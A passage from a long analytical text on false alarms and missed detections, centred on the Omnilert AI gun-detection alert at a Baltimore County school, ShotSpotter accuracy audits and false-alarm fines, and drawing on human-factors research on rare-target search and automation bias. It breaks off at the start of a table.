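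The report also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes moving objects and does not consider race. But software that never receives a person's race could still misidentify objects more often when dark-skinned people hold them, and only a comparison of false flags across groups of students would show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. Testing the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgment.

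### What the filters let through

According to the inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, Omnilert's monitoring service removed 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts the service forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. These figures suggest that for every 10,000 flags the service reviews, the district reviews about 400, of which fewer than 4 require a call to the police.

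| Stage | Alerts | Share needing police |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 10,000 | under 1 in 2,500 |
| Forwarded to the district | 400 | under 1 in 100 |

If Omnilert's service rejected no alerts about real guns, it made the remaining alerts 25 times as likely to need police. That filter is useful, but the district's staff must still reject more than 99 of every 100 alerts they see.

Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures don't mean that the software was wrong about a gun 99 percent of the time. A principal who takes a realistic toy pistol from a student has made good use of an alert without calling anyone. Some alerts that bring police don't involve a gun either. According to the AI Incident Database, on November 7, 2025, police searched Parkville High School, in the same district, over another Omnilert alert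 and found no weapon.

The Baltimore Banner reports that district staff have received thousands of alerts. If that means only 2,000 in two years, the software raised about 50,000 flags, or nearly 70 a day. The district has between 7,000 and 9,500 cameras, depending on the source, so each camera raised, on average, at least one flag every 100 to 140 days. The invented transit agency's rate of one flag per camera every 100 days was therefore realistic.

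These numbers don't include the real guns that reviewers rejected. If a reviewer mistakes a gun for a phone and nobody fires the gun, there is no record of the mistake.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when one bag in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this fourfold increase as very robust across later studies.

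Experts show the same effect at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a city hospital's normal workload, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the separate session.

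People may miss even more targets when those targets are much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players were not professionals, and the rarest items may also have been the least familiar. But Omnilert's reviewers look for something even rarer, since fewer than 0.04 percent of its flags in Baltimore County needed police.

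A gun alert may be easier to review than a mammogram because it comes with an enlarged image of the suspected weapon, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole scene. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, and the researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy to show an effect of rarity. People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon, but they may also look straight at one and require stronger evidence before they call it a target. Drawing a box around the object won't prevent this second kind of error.

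Suppose Omnilert's reviewers missed 30 percent of real guns, the same rate at which the radiologists missed cancers. If they forwarded 4 of every 10,000 flags, they would have wrongly rejected about 2 real guns, along with 9,600 correct rejections. A supervisor who rechecked 1,000 rejected flags would probably find no missed guns.

### Accepting what the machine reports

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, instead makes people more likely to confirm a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the clearest measurement of this bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

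*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is closer to the gun reviewer's situation because it looked specifically at false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI findings and once without. The right-hand column below shows how often they rated a scan as clear when the AI had wrongly marked something on it.

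| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right / AI wrong | Scans rated clear, no AI / false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% / 19.8% | 63.3% / 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% / 24.8% | 60.0% / 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% / 45.5% | 63.3% / 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the smaller one, where each percentage is based on 30 readings. Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even when told the system was unreliable.

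People don't always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers were more willing to overturn it if it came from the AI, and their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent with a human first reader, because the AI's first opinions included more false alarms.

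There seem to be no published experiments on people who review gun alerts, so designers of these systems have to reason from these medical ones. The radiologists had good reason to trust the suggestions they saw, since most were right. Someone who reviews gun alerts all day learns that nearly all are false, and is probably more likely to dismiss a real gun than to accept a false alert. A principal who rarely reviews alerts, and then sees an enlarged picture of a possible gun at their own school, is more like an inexperienced reader. By calling the school's officer, the principal also turned a machine's alert into a person's report, which police may have had less reason to doubt.

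### How much false alarms dull the response

The cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond less to later alarms, is easy to produce in the laboratory. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true.

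Field studies are less consistent. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. By contrast, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found more deaths and injuries from tornadoes in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher.

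A likely reason for the difference is that controllers can check an alert against their own radar screens in seconds, while a family deciding whether to shelter in the basement often can't see the tornado. If so, the cry-wolf effect should be weaker with a detector that supplies a clear image than with one that only sounds an alarm.

Under the threshold rule, answering alarms less often can be correct when few of them are real. The harm comes when people could have recognised a real event but dismiss it as another false alarm. Kenwood's principal did the reverse, treating an alert as urgent even though the system's alerts almost never needed police.

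### What the reviewer sees first

The score is the easiest thing to remove from the reviewer's screen. At Kenwood it was reportedly 90 percent, although fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district needed police. A reviewer who believes the score has little reason to look hard at the picture. But the score can still be useful, since alerts at 90 percent may be more likely to show guns than alerts at 60 percent. The software can put higher-scoring alerts first without displaying the score. An operator who wants to display something should show the record of similar alerts, such as "2 of the last 900 needed police".

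The case for showing reviewers where the suspected gun is located is stronger. Without a box marking it, they would be more likely to miss a gun in a wide view of a crowded corridor. A reasonable screen would show a few seconds of video with the object marked, next to an enlarged still. Movement helps reviewers tell a gun from a bag of chips. The inspector general attributed the Kenwood alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which may look different a second later.

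The wording of the question may also matter, because "Confirm gun?" suggests an answer, while "What is this person holding?" encourages a fresh look. But rewording alone probably won't prevent misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was there. The effect returned when other researchers added the necessary next step of deciding whether the chosen item really was a target.

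*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision separately. For gun alerts, the reviewer could enter a judgement before seeing the score, then keep or change that judgement afterwards. An auditor could then count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score. The extra step takes a few seconds, so an operator might use it only for a sample of alerts or in training.

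### Planted test cases

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets, and most have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, it did not help to make people wait before answering, to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, or to split the image in two. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one worked. That remedy gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

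Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the work instead. In their main test, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10 percent of which had a T. Some students also got 50 extra images at random points in the series, all with a T and followed by feedback. The others got 50 extra images together in the middle, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than without the extra images, and false alarms stayed rare.

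In a later experiment, students looked for both T and O and improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Further tests suggested that planting works because it makes the target seem more common, and that feedback alone helps little. Planting only clear pictures of black pistols may therefore not help reviewers notice a rifle under a coat. The planted images should cover the weapons, angles and poor lighting that the cameras will record.

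Airports in many countries already work this way. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, and immediately notify screeners who find it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training. It is less clear whether the method beats simpler ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image.

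An operator would have to plant about one gun image for every nine real flags to make guns appear in a tenth of the images. At Baltimore County's minimum of nearly 70 flags a day, that is about eight planted images a day, split among the reviewers on duty. Nobody has shown how well planting images works when real targets are as rare as one in 2,500.

Even if planting guns didn't make reviewers any better, it would measure how good they are. Ordinary alerts contain too few guns to do this. Showing that a team has a low miss rate takes many planted guns. By the rule of three, a team that catches all of 30 might still miss 10 percent, and it would have to catch 300 in a row to support a claim that it misses no more than 1 percent.

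The software must also keep planted images from ever leaving the review screen. If a reviewer confirms one, the system should reveal the test and take no further action. A principal who received the image on a phone could set off the response the tests are meant to prevent.

### Workload and second thoughts

A monitoring center should staff for its busiest quarter of an hour, not its daily average. Suppose it has one reviewer and each check takes 30 seconds. If 25 flags an hour arrive at random, a flag waits about 4 seconds on average before the reviewer can look at it. If the rate triples when schools let out, the average wait grows to about 25 seconds, and some flags wait much longer. A second reviewer at those times is a small expense compared with the harm a half-minute delay may cause in a shooting.

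Managers can make misses more likely by rewarding speed. In the experiment with Ts and Ls, students took an average of 2.8 seconds to decide that there was no T, and 3.0 seconds once the extra images had made Ts more common. Someone who has rejected hundreds of flags in a row may also press "no gun" out of habit before taking in the picture. Laboratory volunteers caught many errors of this kind when they could correct their last answer, so an undo button is a simple precaution.

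### One decision, and a cancellation that arrives

Under Baltimore County's rules, only the safety office could validate or cancel an alert. Everyone else who received it was only supposed to observe, but they got the same picture and video link and could call the police themselves. If each of 2,000 alerts went to 15 people, there were 30,000 chances for someone to overlook a cancellation and call the police. Even very careful people will make a mistake that serious at least once in that many chances.

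It is useful to tell a principal about a possible gun in the building because he or she may recognise the student, know that the drama club is rehearsing with a replica, or be close enough to look. An operator can send the principal a different message from the decision-maker's, one that names the person reviewing the alert, gives that person's number and asks for information. For each shift, one person should have the authority to decide, with a named deputy. The other people on the list should know who has that authority without having to look it up.

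A cancellation should change the original alert instead of arriving as another text below it. Anyone who opened the link afterwards would see "cancelled" across the picture at any zoom level, and the system could ask each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation and phone those who don't. The inspector general's preference for the app over text messages is consistent with this approach. The district has put much of its effort into training, including retraining administrators and police in November 2025. Training is worthwhile, but it relies on people remembering a rule in a frightening moment that may come once in a career, while a change to the display would apply to every alert.

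According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the principal sent a screenshot, which software can't alter once it has been forwarded. The organisation represents the students and is hardly neutral, but its proposals deal with this problem better than more training would. It wants the system to log cancellations automatically with police dispatchers, who would check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who checked would have found that the alert had been cancelled at least 11 minutes earlier.

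The Lawyers' Committee also proposes that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. This rule could be dangerous if taken literally, because a principal who sees a gun through the office window must be free to call 911 at once. It should apply only to reports based on the alert. A dispatcher can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the caller saw the gun in person or in an alert.

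### When nobody answers

Omnilert advertises that its software can lock doors and notify police automatically, so it would be technically easy to act on an alert that no reviewer has answered.

Those who favour acting without confirmation can point out that a gunman may kill several people in the time it takes to find a missing reviewer. The reviewer may even be missing because of the attack, if the safety office is in the building under threat or the network has failed. And if a reviewer falls asleep and the software holds every flag without notifying anyone else, nobody may discover the problem until there is a shooting.

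The case for holding unanswered alerts is that few alerts are real. Fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed police in Baltimore County, so sending officers to every unanswered flag makes sense only if a needed response does about 2,500 times as much good as a needless one does harm. For alerts that Omnilert's staff have already passed, the ratio falls to about 100. The district's staff also needed one to two minutes to reject the Kenwood alert, so a rule that called police after 30 seconds without a reply would probably have sent officers before staff cancelled the alert.

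Most of the disagreement goes away if an unanswered alert triggers a milder action than a confirmed one. After 20 or 30 seconds, an unanswered alert could go to a second reviewer, and then to a phone at the school. If nobody has answered after another minute during school hours, the system might lock the outer doors and ask police to send a car to wait nearby until a person has checked the alert. Locking the doors may shut a student outside with a gunman, but staff can quickly unlock them.

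At night, when the building is empty, the same system could reasonably hold the alert and keep phoning. Kenwood at seven in the evening was between these cases, because classes were over but a football team was still outside. The rule should therefore depend on whether people are on the grounds, not on the timetable. Whichever default a school chooses, each unanswered alert should go to a manager the same day, because an operator with many unanswered alerts has too few reviewers.

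## Counting true and false alarms in service

Once a detector is in use, its operator can count true and false alarms instead of forecasting them, provided someone records what each alarm led to. The best-documented example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector made by the American company SoundThinking. Acoustic sensors around a neighbourhood pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from and whether it was gunfire. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides, normally within a minute, whether to alert the police. Public auditors have examined the alerts in several cities, and their results differ widely from the company's.

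### What to record

For every alarm, the log should contain the score, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's decision, the time of each step, the action taken and the disposition, which is the outcome recorded after someone investigates the alarm. The log should also include the software version and threshold, because an update can change what a score means. An entry for the alert at Kenwood High School might look like this.

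| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 90% |
| Evidence shown | Video of a student's hand holding an object |
| Decision | Two district officials and a police representative cancelled the alert |
| Times | Alert 7:04 p.m., cancellation by 7:06, principal's report 7:17, first patrol car 7:23 |
| Action | Armed officers handcuffed and searched four students |
| Disposition | False (bag of chips) |

This incident would look like a harmless alert that staff had cancelled if the log contained only the decision, and like a software error if it contained only the disposition.

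All records of an event also need the same identifier. Chicago police are supposed to copy an alert's ten-digit event number onto the report of any stop they make in response. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) notes that officers often wrote only the last five digits. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert, and many of those referred only to how common alerts were in the area. The number of people stopped because of an alert is therefore unknown.

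The log should keep old entries when someone changes them. Michael Williams spent 11 months in a Chicago jail on a murder charge that prosecutors later dismissed. WTTW News' *Lawsuit Alleges Chicago Police Made False Arrests Based on Faulty ShotSpotter Alerts* describes his complaint, which says ShotSpotter first classified the sound as fireworks. His lawyers could not have learned this from a log that kept only the final classification.

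### Alarms that nobody can settle

Police who answer a gunshot alert may find signs of a shooting, such as a victim or shell casings, or another cause, such as firecrackers, but usually they find nothing. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the outcomes of 940 alerts in June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings and classed 47 as unfounded. The other 771 were "unconfirmed", meaning that officers found no evidence either way.

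Precision depends almost entirely on how one counts those 771. Pittsburgh's records have a similar gap. According to the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), 16 percent of alerts led to a report and under 1 percent to an arrest, while 25 percent were unfounded. Another 45 percent were marked "no report needed", which doesn't show whether anyone fired a gun.

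| Unsettled alerts | New York, June 2023 | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as false | 13% true | about 17% true |
| Left out | 72% true | about 40% true |
| Counted as true | 95% true | about 63% true |

Pittsburgh's auditors classed 63 percent of alerts as productive, counting "no report needed" as a productive result, but said this did not show whether the alerts were a good use of officers' time. More usefully, they applied the same standard to 911 calls about gunfire and got 61 percent. Alerts were therefore about as likely as calls to count as productive, though callers also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

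Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, and 4,556 of them (9.1 percent) ended with a disposition that indicated a gun crime. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no disposition raises the share to 10.9 percent. The dispatch database also tagged 8,379 gunshot events as duplicates, which the inspector general kept in the count. The number of duplicates is so close to the number of alerts with no disposition that many of those alerts may be second alerts about the same shots. If so, 10.9 percent is the better figure.

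Even a confirmed alert may be false. Chicago's gun-crime category includes illegal possession, so an alert set off by a firework counts as a success if officers happen to find someone nearby with an unlicensed pistol. New York accepts a 911 call as confirmation, but the caller may have heard the same firework that triggered the sensors.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97 percent accurate. The figure rests on Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned. It covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and puts accuracy at 97.69 percent. Its "false positive rate" is 0.36 percent, or about 2,400 alerts. (This is a share of alerts, so it is really a false share.)

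An error enters this calculation only if a police department reports it and the company agrees after its own review. All other alerts count as correct, including any that officers could not confirm. In New York, police classed 5 percent of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded, about 14 times Edgeworth's figure. The difference is more likely to come from departments not reporting most of the errors they find than from an unusually bad month in New York.

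Edgeworth Analytics tested for underreporting by removing the clients that reported the fewest suspected errors. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This test would detect a problem caused by a few clients that report little or nothing, but it would miss underreporting by nearly all clients.

New York's contract used another formula, which divides the number of alerts by the alerts plus the shootings that police say the system missed. The target was 90 percent. In July 2022 the company sent 95 alerts for Manhattan and missed 18 shootings, so it scored 95 / 113, or 84 percent. False alerts count toward the score, so another 67 alerts that month, all for fireworks, would have raised it to 162 / 180 and met the target.

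The auditors divided confirmed shootings by alerts and got between 8 and 20 percent in the months they sampled. The contract's figure divides all alerts, true or false, by a total that includes missed shootings. Only the auditors' figure is directly relevant to precision, and neither figure is the hit rate.

Public discussion has made the confusion worse. CBS News described unconfirmed alerts as false in its headline, *ShotSpotter technology sends NYPD after false alarms 87% of the time*, and the comptroller later did much the same in a press release. *Descriptor* (2026), a research paper on gunshot recordings, calls the 13 percent confirmation rate a "true positive rate", which normally means the hit rate.

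### Whether a real shot leaves evidence

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects to treating an alert as false just because police found nothing. Officers may arrive late or search briefly, the shooter may pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. Revolvers don't eject their casings at all. All of this is true, so 13 percent is a poor estimate of precision in New York, and the real figure is probably higher.

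SoundThinking also argues that the alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. But an alert can't confirm its own accuracy, and a count that accepts it as proof will find nearly every alert correct. A recording of a bang can still be useful evidence for a detective. The company adds that police would soon stop relying on a system that sent them on dead-end calls. American police answered burglar alarms for decades even though more than 90 percent were false, so their continued use of a detector is weak evidence that it is accurate.

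If all the New York alerts except the 47 unfounded ones were real, officers confirmed only 122 of 893 shootings, or about one in seven, even though a single 911 call would have been enough to confirm one. The lack of calls could mean that people seldom report gunfire, as the company's supporters would argue, or that many of the alerts were false. Supporters cite a Brookings Institution study which found that only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call, but that study used ShotSpotter data as its record of gunfire. Because a false alert rarely prompts a call about shooting, a system with many false alerts would produce the same low percentage. TribLive reports that 93 percent of Pittsburgh's alerts come without a 911 call, which could also have either explanation.

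A city could settle much of the argument by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unconfirmed alerts. Officers would return in daylight to look for casings, collect private camera footage and knock on doors. Suppose New York had done this for 100 of its 771 unconfirmed alerts and found that 40 were real. Precision would then be about 46 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 54, whereas the existing records allow anything from 13 to 95 percent. The estimate would be a minimum, because some real shots would leave no trace.

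### Looking for missed events

A false alarm brings someone to the scene who can record it. A missed event produces no alarm, so an operator learns of it only from another source. New York counts a shooting as missed when police learn of it from a 911 call or a patrol without having received an alert. Police counted 213 missed shootings in Manhattan in 2022, compared with 1,518 alerts, which gives 88 percent under the contract's formula.

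But those 213 were confirmed shootings, while most of the alerts were not, so a fair comparison counts only confirmed shootings. If police confirmed 20 percent of Manhattan's alerts, the highest share in the months the auditors sampled citywide, the system caught 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, for a hit rate of 59 percent. If they confirmed 13 percent, the hit rate was 48 percent.

Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* counts 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed in the pilot area in Durham, North Carolina. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and people called 911 for 50. The system is designed to detect only outdoor gunfire, which accounts for some of the 26 misses, but eight resulted from human or system error. If the system was not designed to detect any of the other 18, its hit rate was 26 out of 34, or 76 percent.

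Two independent sources can also be used to estimate how many events both missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Durham had 282 confirmed gunshots, of which 34 percent had both an alert and a 911 call, 40 percent had only a call and 26 percent had only an alert. So the system detected 34 of every 74 shots that people called in, or 46 percent. If it detected the same share of all shots, there were about 370, nearly 90 of which neither source reported. The number missed by both was probably higher, because the estimate assumes that sensors and callers miss shots independently, and a loud shot in the open is easier for both to detect.

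These comparisons become harder once people get used to the detector. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, perhaps because residents assumed that police already knew. Fewer calls mean fewer recorded misses, so the system's apparent hit rate rises even if its performance stays the same. Hospital records of gunshot wounds are a steadier check, but they leave out most shots because most shots hit nobody.

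Staged tests avoid this problem because the tester knows when each event happened, but they have to cover the whole system, including the reviewers. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes live-fire tests in Pittsburgh by ShotSpotter's own staff. When six or more sensors contributed, the method located 96 percent of shots to within 15 metres. This is good evidence about location, but it doesn't show how many shots the system would have missed on an ordinary night or how many a reviewer would have dismissed.

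The operator can also review material that the detector didn't flag, but random sampling is nearly useless for very rare events. At the invented transit agency with 10,000 cameras, the detector misses one gun every two years, so staff who watched 1,000 randomly chosen camera-days of unflagged footage would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of finding it. They would do better to check footage that scored just below the threshold and footage from the hours before police recovered a gun nearby.

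The best place to look for gunshots that a detector missed is among the sounds that its software or reviewers dismissed. Of Manhattan's 213 known misses, 57 were among these sounds. The sensors never detected the other 156, so reviewing stored recordings would not have found them.

### What a few events can tell

At a school or a small transit system, even a record with no misses is weak evidence of the hit rate. The table gives the lowest hit rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence.

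| Real events | If the detector caught all | If it missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

For 30 or more events without a miss, the rule of three gives nearly the same upper limit on the miss rate as the exact calculation. With only three events, it gives a limit of 100 percent, so the exact calculation is better. Durham's 26 out of 34 is consistent with any hit rate from about 59 to 89 percent.

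Changes are even harder to see. Suppose a school has three real events a year and a software update lowers the hit rate from 90 to 60 percent. The detector would still catch all three in about one year out of five. With the old software, it would have missed at least one in about a quarter of years, so a single miss is weak evidence that anything has changed. Because its annual hit rate depends mostly on chance, the school should investigate the cause of every miss and rely on staged tests after each update.

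False alarms are usually common enough to measure. Managers may therefore tune the system to the false alarm count, raising the threshold until complaints stop without noticing that the hit rate is falling.

### What to publish

New York's auditors asked the police to publish the number of alerts, the share confirmed, the known misses, the staff time spent on unconfirmed alerts, and response times compared with those for 911 calls. The police replied that shooting figures change as investigations proceed and that people unfamiliar with the data could misread them. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to date each table and revise it later. Publishing true, false and unsettled alerts separately would prevent most misreadings, since readers could see how much the results depend on the unsettled ones.

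Citywide averages hide large differences between places. Two of Chicago's police districts received nearly a quarter of the alerts. The share of post-alert stops in which police found a gun ranged from 4.7 percent in one district to 17.2 percent in another. Percentages from small sites can mislead. A school with 20 alerts and no real gun could have a long-run precision of nearly 15 percent, so it is better to publish the counts and combine several years.

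False alarms can also burden one group more than another even when precision is equal. Suppose 13 percent of alerts are true in each of two neighbourhoods, but one gets ten times as many alerts per resident because it has more sensors. Police will be sent there to look for a nonexistent gunman ten times as often per resident. An operator should therefore publish false alarms per resident as well as precision, along with counts by race and age of the people stopped, searched or injured. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests publishing burglar alarm companies' false alarm rates so that buyers can compare them. AI vendors' rates could be published too if cities agreed on one definition of a false alarm.

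Harm per alarm shows the practical consequences of these percentages. In June 2023, New York's officers spent 427 hours at the scenes of unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, or 3.5 hours for each confirmed shooting. Both figures double if two officers went each time. Through the alerts, police learned of 33 confirmed shootings that nobody had reported to 911. In Chicago, the inspector general could link 1,740 stopped people to alerts, about one for every 29 alerts. Averages should appear beside a list of the worst cases, because a year in jail barely changes an average over 50,000 alerts.

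### When to suspend automatic action

Few cities seem to have decided in advance what result would make them switch a detector off. In Manhattan, ShotSpotter fell short of 90 percent in 30 of 41 months from August 2019, and the service continued. After March 2022, the police could get a credit on their bill for a shortfall. The comptroller refused to register the contract's renewal in 2025 because of procurement rules, and according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the audit was not a factor.

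Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that in November 2026 the city's voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection. The city is revising its plan for a trial, which it could use to agree on definitions and limits before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

The simplest limit for a system that acts automatically is a number of false actions. Suppose a school expects two false lockdowns a year from its detector and decides to suspend automatic locking after the sixth in any 12 months. If the forecast is right, chance alone will produce six or more in only about one year in 60. If the true rate is six a year, the detector will reach the limit within a year slightly more than half the time. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The school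 may well prefer the lower limit if each false lockdown frightens 1,000 children.

Proving statistically that precision is too low would take longer. If the school's threshold for a lockdown is a 10 percent chance of a real gun, then by the rule of three it would need 30 false lockdowns in a row to be confident that precision is below that level. No school would or should tolerate that many. Serious harm needs its own limit, such as suspending the system after any injury or confrontation at gunpoint until someone independent of the vendor has reviewed the case.

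The rule must also specify how to count alarms that are neither confirmed nor unfounded. New York's June 2023 figures would fail a rule requiring at least 20 percent of alarms to be confirmed, but would pass one allowing at most 10 percent to be unfounded. Under the second rule, an operator close to the limit could avoid suspension by recording doubtful alarms as unconfirmed rather than unfounded.

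The school can suspend automatic locking but leave the detector on, with alerts still going to a reviewer who can lock the doors. This keeps most of the benefit if the detector is better than its record, and lets the school keep collecting the data it needs to decide whether to restore automatic locking.

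## Deciding who pays for false alarms and missed events

The owner of a burglar alarm decides where the sensors go, who learns the code and when to replace the battery. If the alarm trips by mistake, the owner loses a few minutes, the police lose most of an hour of officer time, and someone across town may wait longer for help. The monitoring company collects the same monthly fee whether or not the alarm is false, and may fear a lawsuit if it fails to report a real burglary. Neither the owner nor the company has much reason to prevent false alarms, because most of the harm falls on other people.

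A city that wants to charge for false alarms first has to decide what they cost. *Georgia Electronic Life Safety & System Association v. City of Sandy Springs* (2020), a ruling by the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court, reports that the Atlanta suburb had 9,292 false police alarms in 2016, which took 4,424 hours and cost about $118,000, or $13 each. In Seattle, the police cost of a false alarm was $123, according to Governing's *Police Verify Dangers First to Reduce False Alarms*. The Sandy Springs cost works out to about $27 an hour, so it probably covers little besides wages. Neither city's figure seems to include delays to other calls or the risk of a wrongful confrontation.

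### Fining the owner

Most cities that charge for false alarms bill the owner, and only after several in a year. Baltimore County Government's *False Alarm Fees* sets a typical scale. The first two in a calendar year are free, the third costs $70, and the fee rises to $700 for a home or $1,000 for a business. At the Seattle average of one false alarm every five years, an owner would have three in the same year about once in a thousand years. Fines like these give ordinary owners no reason to be careful, though their occasional mistakes add up to a large share of the total.

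Charging owners fees and fines for false alarms has mostly had weak results. Salt Lake City turned to verified response because its fees hadn't reduced false alarms enough. Sandy Springs began fining owners in 2012. Security Sales & Integration's *Sandy Springs Tweaks False Alarm Ordinance Before June 19 Effective Date* reports the city's account that calls fell in the first year but not substantially after that, and that there were still about 10,000 a year in 2017. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also describes early reductions that don't last. The City of Seattle says that raising owners' fines had no significant effect there or nationally, though it was defending its decision to bill alarm companies instead.

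Montgomery County, Maryland, offers the strongest evidence for fines. They ranged from $25 for a home's second false alarm to $1,000 for its 15th, and reached $4,000 for a business's 20th. The county's police cut their responses to false alarms by about 60 percent. Montgomery County Police Department's *False Alarm Reduction Program Annual Report for 2013* says that responses were still falling in the program's eighteenth year. But the county also registers users, makes companies check alarms by phone and turns some requests away. Police did not respond to 6,861 requests in 2023, according to the Montgomery County Police Department's *False Alarm Reduction Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024). *Governing* notes that the study behind the 60 percent figure did not separate the effects of these measures. Persistent enforcement seems to work, but how much the fines contributed is unknown.

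Enforcement is also expensive. Dallas spent more than $650,000 on its program in 2004, or about $10 for every alarm call it received. Without much follow-up, a city may collect as little as 60 percent of its fines, and cities that hire a private firm may still collect only 60 or 70 percent. If 65 percent of owners pay, a $100 fine costs the average offender $65. Cities are supposed to be able to use permits to identify whom to bill, but many owners never apply for one, and some alarm companies don't tell customers they need one.

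Some cities waive the fine for owners who attend a class. Phoenix and Bellevue, Washington, reported that as few as 10 percent of those who attended had another false alarm, while Memphis and Fort Lauderdale had less success. Even 10 percent may not be a large improvement. If false alarms came at random at Seattle's average rate, only about 17 percent of owners would have one in the following year without a class.

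### Billing the alarm company

Seattle bills the monitoring company $115 for a false burglar alarm, $230 for a false panic or robbery alarm, and $30 if the company cancels the call before officers arrive. The company may pass the charge on. At one false alarm every five years, $115 comes to $23 a year per site, which few owners would notice. But a company with 10,000 customers would owe about $230,000 a year, enough to justify replacing bad sensors and training customers. Seattle's false alarms fell by more than half between 2002 and 2009, but the city also began requiring a second phone call, so the fees probably caused only part of the drop.

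Sandy Springs copied the idea in 2017 with much higher charges. It fined the alarm company $25 for a site's first false alarm, $250 for the second and third, and $500 for each one after that. *Bill causes Sandy Springs, Brookhaven to rethink false alarm law* (Brasch, 2021) gives the city's figures for all alarm calls, including panic alarms.

| Year | Alarm calls | Fines | What changed |
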